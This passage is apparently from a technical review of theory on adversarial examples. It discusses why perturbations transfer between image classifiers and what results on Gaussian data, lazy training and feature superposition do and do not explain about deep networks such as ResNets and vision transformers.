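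*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) found that a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on a two-class Gaussian problem even when an adversary has altered the training data so strongly that almost all of it is in effect mislabelled. The same doesn't happen on CIFAR-10, so success on Gaussian data is weak evidence about photographs.

### How far this is from a ResNet

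A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 has ten classes and many layers, and its hidden features change substantially during training, whereas lazy training assumes that they hardly change. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* acknowledges that its theory captures only low-level features, meaning the training images themselves. A mixture of raw cat photographs is a blur because cats appear in different poses and places. A deep network can respond to a patch of fur wherever it appears, and an attack on that network can presumably add something like fur to an image, but neither proof describes such patterns.

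More recent theory covers more realistic networks but addresses related questions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns whether small perturbations exist, which doesn't settle whether another network could learn from them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) hypothesises that adversarial training removes non-robust features because each feature that an attack can flip adds to the training loss, and these features also interfere more with others inside the network. That would fit the low scores from a robust source model, but the paper presents it as an intuition, not a proof.

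*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) most directly addresses what perturbations share. It starts from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An attack can use these overlaps to promote the target class and suppress the original one at the same time. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data should have similar weaknesses, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. The predicted geometry appeared in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. But a shared weakness caused by overlapping features need not be a pattern that predicts the class in real photographs. The paper also doesn't derive how well a new network would do on clean images after training on such perturbations.
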